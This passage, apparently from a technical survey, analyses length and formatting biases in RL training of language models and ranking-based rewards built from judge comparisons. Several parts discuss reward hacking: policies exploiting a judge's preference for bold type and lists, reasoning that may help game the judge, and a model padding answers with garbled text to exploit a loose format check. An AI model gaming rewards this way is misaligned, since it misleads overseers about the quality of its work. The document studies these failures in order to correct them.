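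The drawback is that long responses now have more total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the push toward successes is proportional to the successes' average length, and the push away from failures is proportional to the failures' average length. If failures average 800 tokens and successes 400, the failures have twice the total weight. In the paper's training runs, failures were longer, and the loss drifted well away from zero.

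They call this a bias, although according to the derivation by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the extra weight is part of the correct gradient. The two papers address different concerns, since a gradient can be right on average and still make training unstable when one side of the update has much more weight than the other.

Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately for successes and failures, then weights each average by its number of responses. Huang and colleagues compared this rule with GRPO's and DAPO's on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Balanced Aggregation ended training with the highest accuracy in three of the four cases, mostly by small margins. The largest gain was for Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 47.0 per cent across six benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for GRPO's averaging and 43.6 for DAPO's. DAPO's rule tended to do better where response lengths varied widely,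 and GRPO's where failures were much longer than successes.

Each of these rules sets how much a token's weight depends on the length of its response. *λ-GRPO* (2025) controls this dependence with a single learnable parameter. Zero is neutral towards length, positive values favour longer responses, and negative values favour shorter ones.

### A stronger effect that shortens responses

In GSPO, a later algorithm, the same division by length makes responses shorter. The reason involves clipping. Training usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses, and the policy changes with each update. The algorithm therefore compares the text's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. If the ratio has already moved too far in the direction of the update, clipping stops that text from contributing. GRPO applies this test to each token, while GSPO applies it to the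 whole response, using the geometric mean of the token ratios.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) points out that GSPO drops far more tokens this way. A common setting also lets the ratio rise further than it can fall, so clipping removes more failures than successes. In GRPO, successes and failures have roughly equal weight in the update, so the preference for long failures offsets much of the preference for short successes. In GSPO, successes dominate, so responses get shorter.

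Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by the response's length, which cancels the division. The table compares the two algorithms on two models, using accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model and algorithm | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
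| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Here an algorithm without the length term produced longer and better responses. An algorithm that is unbiased about length should therefore lengthen reasoning if doing so solves more problems.

The training data also affect response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO on a mixed set of science questions, and its responses kept getting shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems and kept the same algorithm, its responses grew longer.

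### Conflicting results on averaging

Researchers disagree about which averaging rule causes length inflation. Liu, Chen and colleagues blame averaging within each response, which divides by the response's own length. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant Group and Renmin University trained a trillion-parameter reasoning model. In its comparison on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, giving every token equal weight made reasoning traces grow considerably, while averaging within each response kept their length flat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, also recommends averaging within each response when length creeps up and accuracy does not.

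The results may be compatible, because averaging within each response has two opposite effects on length. It weakens both the reinforcement of long successes and the penalty on long failures. The first effect could keep traces short when a strong base model is starting to solve more problems through longer reasoning. The second could dominate when a small model produces many long failures.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides some evidence for the second effect. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging, its incorrect responses became much longer than its correct ones. Training was also unstable, because response lengths within a group varied widely and so did the weights. A distilled model of similar size, whose response lengths varied less, trained stably under the same rule. No single experiment has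 yet varied the averaging rule, model strength and question difficulty together, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Reasoning that costs nothing

The averaging rule cannot be the whole explanation, since there is also a reason for traces to grow under a perfectly neutral algorithm. Let $Q(T)$ be the expected score of an answer written after a trace of $T$ tokens. If the reward depends only on the answer, more reasoning pays as long as $Q$ rises at all. With a cost of $c$ per token, it would pay only up to the point where

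$$Q'(T) = c$$

Without a cost, growth stops only where further reasoning no longer improves the score, or where it reaches the maximum length.

GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, so even a very small improvement can become a strong signal. Noise in real scores weakens that signal in any one group, but it averages out over many groups because it raises the scores of long traces in some and short traces in others. A real benefit of longer reasoning, however slight, consistently raises the scores of long traces, so it does not average out.

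*Nemotron 3 Nano* does not count the growth of reasoning traces in NVIDIA's preference training as reward hacking, because the judge read only the answers. NVIDIA compares the growth to that of DeepSeek-R1, which spent more computation on reasoning to earn better rewards. The preference data differs in that its prompts are mostly everyday requests that need little reasoning.

Because the judge doesn't see the reasoning trace, a preference for long traces can't explain why they grew, but indirect reward hacking still could. A longer trace could help the policy plan an answer that exploits the judge's biases, for example one with more sections or more confident wording. The judge would then score the answer too highly, and training would reinforce the reasoning that produced it. Some of the growth in length was also in the answers themselves, which the judge could see.

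To separate these explanations, one could collect answers to the same prompts after short and long traces, match them for length and formatting, and have people or a different judge compare them. If they still prefer the answers that followed long traces, the extra thinking improved quality. If only the judge used in training prefers those answers, the extra thinking helped the model exploit that judge. If no judge prefers them, the traces probably grew for some other reason, such as the averaging rule.

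After NVIDIA added a preference for shorter responses within each group, verbosity fell by 30 per cent during training, with no loss of accuracy. Much of the extra text therefore did little for accuracy. This fits the idea that reasoning traces lengthen because extra text helps slightly and is not penalised, but it would also fit traces that had grown without any benefit.

### Growth on questions already solved

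Tang and colleagues found that responses to simple questions that their model answered correctly at the first attempt kept getting longer as training went on. They call this length inertia. They also found that when they doubled the maximum response length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average length nearly doubled on both easy and hard questions, while the reward barely improved.

They attribute the inertia to their first-stage training loss, which sums over tokens without dividing by length. They think this gives long sequences more credit, so the model learns that writing more is a safe way to earn reward. The loss cannot fully explain why responses to solved questions get longer. When every response in a group is correct, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy, whichever averaging rule the algorithm uses. The growth must come from training on other questions.

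The measurement is also open to some doubt. A question answered correctly at the first attempt may still have had failures among its other responses. And if the researchers chose a new set of solved questions from each batch, the set would have included harder questions as the model improved, and those need longer solutions.

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of questions at the start of training, choosing only those for which every sampled response was correct. They used GRPO's original averaging instead of the summed loss that Tang and colleagues blame. Responses to these questions still grew longer, so growth on solved questions does not depend on that loss. Responses to separate test questions also grew longer.

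Their explanation is that habits spread from hard questions to easy ones. On hard questions, doubting and rechecking often help, so training reinforces words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to open a new stretch of reasoning. Because the same parameters produce the answers to easy questions, these words become more common there too. Wu and colleagues counted the words during training and found that their use rose both on questions the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60 per cent of the time, with a larger rise on the hard ones. The count does not prove that the words cause the extra length. But the always-solved questions had no influence of their own on training, so the rise on them is hard to explain without some kind of spillover.

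The spillover seems to work in the other direction too. Wu and colleagues intervened only in groups where every response was correct, cutting off any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and scoring it again. A response that lost its final answer now counted as a failure, so the policy learned to avoid such outliers. The cuts affected only about 0.5 per cent of responses. Yet on AIME 2024, a set of hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses shortened from 13,088 tokens to 4,903, and its accuracy rose from 55.1 to 62.6 per cent. The runs also had an 8,000-token limit during training, which probably accounts for part of the reduction. Training the same model with DAPO gave 57.6 per cent accuracy at 9,983 tokens per response.

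### When longer traces help and when they hurt

This growth is waste only to the extent that shorter traces would have done as well. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several methods of length control, each at different strengths, to get policies with different average response lengths. They tested the policies on four mathematics benchmarks, and those from one model on programming too. In most cases accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best length-controlled version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7 per cent of problems with about 6,600 tokens per response. The version without length control solved 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000.

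To find out why accuracy fell, they sampled many responses to each problem and looked at the most common answer. As responses got longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of individual responses was flat or falling. But more of the individual responses differed from it. For example, if 70 per cent of responses to a problem are right and longer reasoning leads more of them to various wrong answers, the share may fall to 50 per cent. The right answer is still the most common one, but a user who gets a single response is less likely to see it.

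Very short responses also gave scattered answers, but because the policy had not reasoned long enough to settle on one. The most common answer was often wrong. The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. A system that samples many responses and takes a vote can benefit from traces that are too long for a system that answers once.

The decline remained when Nohara and colleagues raised the limit on test responses from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so truncation was not the cause. The pattern also held when they compared policies after equal training time, so the short-response policies did not do worse merely because they had processed fewer tokens. However, each point on their curves is a separately trained policy, and a length penalty can change more about a policy than the length of its responses, so the curves do not show what would happen if one shortened a given model's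 traces.

Two of the three models were exceptions on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, where they kept improving with length throughout the range tested. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3 to 21.5. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) also reports that accuracy on hard mathematics rises steadily with the length allowed. It finds that shorter responses are more often correct early in training but that this advantage fades, so a preference for brevity that is harmless at first may become harmful later.

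The benefit tapers off sharply in the final version of Ring-Zero, a much larger model. Tang and colleagues trained it to work in three modes with different length limits and tested it on two mathematics competitions from 2026.

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

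Going from the low to the medium mode added more than 20 points on both AIME and HMMT. Going from medium to high used about 12,700 more tokens and added only 0.6 points on AIME, but 4.3 on HMMT, where the model made more mistakes.

The effect of a length limit also depended on difficulty in the 32-billion-parameter model of Wu and colleagues. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens cut the model's average length on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, from 3,557 tokens to 861, while its accuracy stayed at about 94 per cent. On the harder AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 72.4 to 65.3 per cent. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it scored 73.2 per cent on AIME 2024, using fewer than half the original model's tokens. A limit that removes only waste from easy questions can thus remove necessary reasoning from hard ones. The best length is presumably much shorter for the everyday requests in preference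 training than for competition mathematics, although none of these experiments measured it.

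## Judges that reward formatting, and rewards that require it

An answer's formatting can affect a judge's score even if the judge never sees the reasoning trace. Many judges have a formatting bias towards lists, bold type or exclamation marks. Developers also reward some structures on purpose, such as valid JSON, a data format that other programs can read, or tags around the reasoning. A program can check for these structures, but no rule specifies how much bold type an answer should have.

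### How consistently judges prefer formatting

Chat models mostly format their answers in Markdown, which marks layout with typed symbols, such as two asterisks on either side of a phrase to make it bold. A program can therefore count most formatting features by searching for these symbols. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted such features in preference data. In Chatbot Arena votes, 18.5 per cent of the preferred answers contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8 per cent of the rejected ones. These counts alone do not show a bias, because better models may use more exclamation marks.

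Zhang and colleagues removed a formatting feature from responses that had it and asked judges to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should prefer the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often six judges preferred it across 200 pairs per feature, with ties counted as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
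| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| FsfairX (conventional reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after debiasing) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

The first three judges, which compare two responses directly, favoured all four features, so side-by-side comparison does not prevent formatting bias. Biases toward different features also vary independently. ArmoRM was neutral about lists but almost always preferred bold type. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further on data meant to remove several biases, though not formatting bias. It had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX and a stronger one for lists.

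These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. When two responses have the same words, even a tiny preference for bold type decides nearly every comparison. A tiny preference can still matter in GRPO, which magnifies differences between close scores. The test also assumes that the formatting was useless, which is a safer assumption for exclamation marks than for lists, which can make a series of steps easier to follow.

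### Formatting against correctness

One can measure the strength of a formatting bias by testing formatting against something that should matter more, such as correctness. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For the safety prompts, a correct response answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one. GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown.

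Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the three comparisons in which the styles match. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response does.

The judge with the best average, an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 per cent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. Its Hard accuracy in mathematics was 28.4 per cent, so when the wrong solution had the more elaborate style, the judge chose it more than two-thirds of the time. By contrast, a SOLAR model scored 57.5 per cent on Easy and 69.4 on Hard, which suggests a preference for plainer answers.

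However, RM-Bench does not separate the effect of formatting from that of length. Two of the three Hard comparisons compare a concise response with a detailed one, so length may explain much of the result. The third compares plain text with Markdown at a similar level of detail, but the lengths still differ. Correct responses to the safety prompts averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without. Markdown symbols alone are unlikely to account for that gap, so GPT-4o probably removed some content along with the formatting.

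Researchers still use the test, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), and larger judges have not solved it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model that led the RewardBench ranking in December 2025. It scored 92.8 per cent on Easy, 79.7 on Normal and 52.4 on Hard. Fein and colleagues found that current judges also reward or penalise text for resembling the writing style of particular language models. Their linear correction did not remove this bias.

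### From the judge to the policy

Very little biased data is enough to create a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with bold type or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold versions 57.5 per cent of the time and list versions 51.0 per cent. They then added pairs in which the formatted version of a response always won. When these pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the preference for bold type rose to 88.0 per cent, and the preference for lists rose to 77.5 per cent in a separate run with list pairs.

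Policies trained against such judges learned to format more heavily. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold type and lists, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) increased both, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues then started from a less biased model and compared a single round of DPO with PPO and a repeated form of DPO, in both of which the policy keeps writing new responses for the judge to score. Both methods increased formatting more than the single round did. Adding formatting is easier than improving an argument, and repeated scoring gives the policy more chances to learn that formatting raises the reward.

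Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared the chat-model rankings of policies with and without a statistical control for style. Policies trained with judges that had higher Hard accuracy on chat prompts lost less when the control was applied. But the comparison included only four judges, each trained on a different dataset, so other differences in the data could explain the link.

### Style control on a public leaderboard

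Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site describes how it added style to this regression. For models $A$ and $B$, the predicted probability that $A$ wins becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \operatorname{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

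where $\beta$ is the strength of a model, $f_k$ is a count of one style feature in its answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the votes. The four features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional. Before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates all the coefficients together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

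| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The effects of Markdown are small when the regression controls for length. Leaving length out more than triples the coefficient for lists, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

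The control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and noted that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short and users dislike them, so part of the length coefficient may reflect refusals. If so, the control wrongly removes some of the penalty for refusing. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may be better in ways the regression does not measure.

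In April 2025 the project, by then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to the style features it controls for. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, 0.029 or less for each Markdown feature, and −0.004 for emojis. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The near-zero coefficient for emojis agrees with the preference data of Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 favoured emojis and human voters did not. An AI judge can therefore favour formatting that the people it stands in for do not.

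### Correcting individual neurons in the judge

Style control adjusts a ranking of finished models, but training requires a corrected score for every response. Shinoda and colleagues propose CIRM, which corrects scores without retraining the reward model by changing a few of its neuron activations while it scores a response.

They first run 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and record every neuron's activation at the last token. For each response they also count five features: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, the double asterisks that mark bold type, and the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt. Next they compute the rank correlation between each neuron and each feature, and select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. A search on the same examples sets $k$ for each feature. Finally, they fix the selected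 neurons at their median activations $m^*$ whenever the model scores a response. The comparison of responses $x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

The selected neurons now have the same values for both responses, so they no longer indicate which has more bold type. Any useful information they carried is lost too.

In one example, the question was why leaves change colour in autumn. FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long answer that used bold type and included a made-up "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct one. After the correction, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct answer scored higher.

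The effect was small across RM-Bench. The table compares CIRM against a penalty of 0.001 points per character and against the length calibration of Huang and colleagues. GRM is a reward model with 2 billion parameters.

| Judge | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
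| GRM | Length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

As Shinoda and colleagues stress, CIRM largely avoids the losses on Easy that the length corrections cause, but it also removes little of the bias, and for FsfairX the Hard accuracy fell slightly. The search selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM and only 1,900 in FsfairX, which may explain the difference. The length calibration overcorrected FsfairX, leaving it much more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer of the two than when it was the more elaborate.

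CIRM hardly affected the judges' preference for bold type. Shinoda and colleagues compared the responses that each judge ranked best and worst out of five to the same prompt. When the two differed in bold type, GRM's top-ranked response had more of it 65.3 per cent of the time without CIRM and 65.0 per cent with it. For FsfairX, the share rose from 67.1 to 68.3 per cent. The length penalty, which does not take formatting into account, lowered the share to 55.4 per cent for GRM and 59.3 per cent for FsfairX.

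Policies trained with DPO on the corrected labels had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of two policies and two judges, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The ordinary win rate rose in three. But the correction did not make FsfairX's labels less biased on most of the five features, so something other than reduced bias may have produced the gains. Gemma-2-9B, one of the policies, averaged 14.8 bold markers per answer before training, 21.2 after training on GRM's labels, and 20.1 after training with CIRM.

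### Rewards that require a structure

Developers who want a particular structure can have a program check for it and include the result in the reward. Tang and colleagues tested two such checks on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser one required only tags around the reasoning, while the stricter one also required tags around the answer, followed immediately by the end-of-response token.

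Under the looser rule, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The policy kept appending garbled text after its answer, which the rule did not penalize because it did not cover anything after the reasoning. The stricter rule stopped the growth. The extra length came from the gap in the looser rule, not from a biased judge or useful extra reasoning.

How the format check enters the reward matters as much as what it checks. Tang and colleagues define the reward as a sum,

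$$r_i = r_{\text{acc},i} + r_{\text{format},i}$$

where each part is 0 or 1. A wrong answer can then earn half the maximum for its tags alone. A hard condition instead gives credit for the answer only if the format is right, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is the same as multiplying the parts. The table shows both versions for a group of four responses, with the advantages in brackets.

| Response | Sum | Hard condition |
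|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct format | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) |

The sum gives a wrong answer in the right format the same reward as a correct answer in the wrong format. On a question that no response solves, it can reinforce wrong answers. If all four responses are wrong and three have the right format, each of those three gets an advantage of +0.58. Under the hard condition, all four rewards are zero, so the group has no effect.

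That can be a disadvantage early in training. If a base model hardly ever produces the required tags, a hard condition gives nearly every response zero, and the policy learns neither the format nor the task. A sum lets it learn the format first. Once nearly all responses have the right format, that part of the reward is the same for everyone and cancels out of the advantages. (Tang and colleagues also state that under the stricter rule only properly terminated responses received any credit, which describes a hard condition, although their formula is a sum.)

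The same choice arises with a judge that gives graded scores. If a valid format adds one point, a response with a quality score of 3.4 and valid JSON beats one with a score of 4.0 and a missing bracket. That ranking may be right if a program has to read the output, but wrong if a person does. If a valid format is a hard condition, an invalid response should get a lower reward than every valid one. Resetting its reward to 0 doesn't ensure this, because the scores of a conventional reward model have no fixed zero. FsfairX gave both answers about autumn leaves roughly −3, so if one of them were invalid, resetting its reward to 0 would make it win.

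### Do the remedies for length bias carry over?

Penalizing length also reduces some formatting, such as bold type, but it can shift the bias to other features. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on GRM's labels with the length penalty, answers averaged 0.66 exclamation marks, compared with 0.50 without the penalty.

Formatting is harder to correct for directly than length, because most responses have no bold type. Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two-headed reward model to formatting. The method relies on measuring the correlation between a feature and the reward in each small batch of training data. Bold type appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of responses, so many batches had none and the correlation could not be measured. The correction removed most of the bias but reduced the judge's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 98.3 to 84.2 per cent.

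They solved this by grouping the pairs that contained the feature and skipping the correction for batches without it. A judge corrected this way for bold type and lists preferred the bold version 50.5 per cent of the time and the list version 53.0 per cent, down from 89.0 and 92.5. Its accuracy on chat comparisons was 97.2 per cent. Deleting every pair with bold type or lists removed the bias equally well, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data, and chat accuracy dropped to 92.2 per cent.

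So the approach works for two features that developers name in advance. Headings, tables, emojis and links would each need a separate count, whereas length needs only one. One preference can also grow while another shrinks, as in the OffsetBias result.

When a user asks for a particular format, such as a comparison table, using it is part of answering well, and a penalty on that format would reward ignoring the request. Tone raises the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena (formerly LMArena) says this is probably because some users ask the chatbot to mock them. Users also ask for long answers, but an answer can roughly meet a target length, whereas it either includes a requested table or doesn't. A formatting penalty would therefore have to depend on the prompt, which requires a way to decide which format each prompt calls for.

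Another option is to strip the Markdown from all responses before the judge compares them. The gap between Normal and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench suggests that judges do better when styles match. But without the Markdown, the judge couldn't tell whether the policy had supplied a table the user wanted, so a separate check would have to cover requested formats.

Format control in ranking-based rewards is almost untested. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the scores of conventional reward models, Shinoda and colleagues used only DPO, and Tang and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. None trained a policy on a reward built from rankings or pairwise wins that included a formatting term. Judges that compare responses directly were among the most biased in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so ranking-based rewards may need format control at least as much as conventional ones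 do.

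## Building a reward from rankings and pairwise comparisons

GRPO requires a numeric reward for every response in a group, but a generative judge usually compares two responses at a time. One way to get a number is to use the judge's confidence. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the judge compares each response with a single reference response, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token declaring the new response better. A ranking-based reward instead uses only the judge's verdicts, or the order that follows from them.

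### Order and size

One argument for ranking is that preference labels typically record which of two responses people preferred, but not by how much. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha et al., 2026) argues that a reward model trained on such labels is therefore more reliable about the order of responses than about the size of the gap between their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss ties that gap to the probability that one response is preferred, which can differ from how much better the response is. If nearly everyone prefers an essay without a spelling mistake to the same essay with one, the gap in scores should be large even though the difference in quality is tiny. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) adds that a conventional reward model's scores are unbounded, which can make a group's mean and standard deviation unstable.

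Another problem with generative judges is that their greater accuracy may not produce a much better policy. Wang and colleagues trained a conventional and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same human preferences. The generative model was much better at picking the better of two responses. But when its token probabilities served as rewards, the resulting policy scored 31.4 per cent on AlpacaEval, only slightly above the 30.5 per cent for the policy trained with the conventional model. By the time a judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict is practically settled, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that rated one response at a time, 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

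A drawback of ranking is that it discards the gaps between scores even when they are accurate. Suppose four responses have rewards of 4.5, 4.4, 4.3 and 1.0. GRPO's usual advantages are +0.64, +0.58, +0.51 and −1.73, so training reinforces the three good responses and suppresses the poor one. If the rewards are replaced by the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training suppresses the third response although it is nearly as good as the first. Ranking therefore helps only if the gaps between scores contain more noise than information.

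### Counting wins

In the simplest method of Wang and colleagues, the judge compares every pair of responses in a group of $m$, and each response earns a reward for every win:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. Their main experiments use eight responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, so rewards range from 0 to 0.7.

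A judge that reasons before its verdict may give a different verdict when run again, so Wang and colleagues also tested a version that takes the majority of eight verdicts on each pair. They randomized the order of the two responses to offset position bias.

Verdicts can also form a cycle. Suppose response A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so win counts can't rank them. The repair uses the Kemeny rule, which favors the order that overrules the fewest votes. Finding that order exactly is slow for large groups, so the algorithm approximates it by accepting verdicts from most to least lopsided and dropping any that would close a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, then drops C over A. The resulting order, A, B, C, overrules 8 of the 24 votes. Leaving out this repair lowered AlpacaEval scores by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter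 judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

For policies that reason before answering, Wang and colleagues add 1 to the reward if the response has the required tags. In a group of eight, a response can earn at most 0.7 from wins, so a correctly tagged response with no wins still scores higher than an untagged one with seven. Format therefore takes priority over quality, much as it would under a hard condition. In a group of 16, however, the best response could earn 1.5 from wins, enough to make up for missing tags.

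In one of their experiments, performance was stable for values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and fell gradually above 1, which they attribute to amplified noise. But multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Changing $\alpha$ does change the weight of wins relative to the format reward, and that may be the real cause of the decline.

### Do win counts carry margins?

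Wang and colleagues want a reward to preserve the judge's order and to differ more when responses differ more in quality. They argue that win counts do both, since a much better response beats more of its competitors.

If a judge is consistent, so that all its verdicts agree with a single order, the difference in wins between two responses depends only on how many others fall between them in that order. The best of eight responses has seven wins, the next has six, and so on down to zero. Four responses with true qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0 get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and so do four with qualities of 9, 6, 4 and 2.

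Win counts can reflect margins, meaning how much better one response is than another, when the judge is inconsistent. If its verdicts are close to random for nearly equal responses and almost always the same for very unequal ones, nearly equal responses will have similar win counts on average. But majority voting and repairing cycles both aim to remove this inconsistency, which also removes the information about margins.

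The published algorithm discards the margins. It turns the verdicts into a total order, with or without the repair, and then rewards each response for the number of responses ranked below it. The rewards are therefore always evenly spaced, even where the formula above would give two responses the same number of wins. A simple alternative would be to add up vote shares, so that a win by 8 votes to 0 counts as 1 and a win by 5 to 3 counts as 0.625. This would keep some information about margins as long as the judge's votes split more evenly on closer pairs.

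### Fixed anchors

The other method of Wang and colleagues compares the responses with $n$ anchors, which are responses to the same prompt that a fixed reference policy wrote before training:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

Comparisons with anchors can reflect how far apart responses are in quality, even when the judge is consistent. Suppose eight anchors have qualities of 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 8.5. The responses with qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0 beat 8, 8, 8 and 1 of them, so the rewards reflect the large gap but not the small ones. If every response in a group beats every anchor, the rewards are equal and the learning signal disappears. *Tournament Style RL* presents a similar method that rewards a response by the share of fixed reference answers it beats. These answers span a range of quality, which should make equal rewards less likely. The method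 outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks, such as writing stories and giving supportive advice, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed anchors make training more stable. Anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so the same response would receive a lower reward as training went on. GRPO reduces this problem by subtracting the group mean, which cancels the part of the decline shared by all responses in the group.

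The table shows their main results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers. All the judges were also based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and read only the final answer. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 h |
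| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 h |
| Win counts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 h |
| Win counts, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 15.2 h |
| Anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 h |
| Anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 h |

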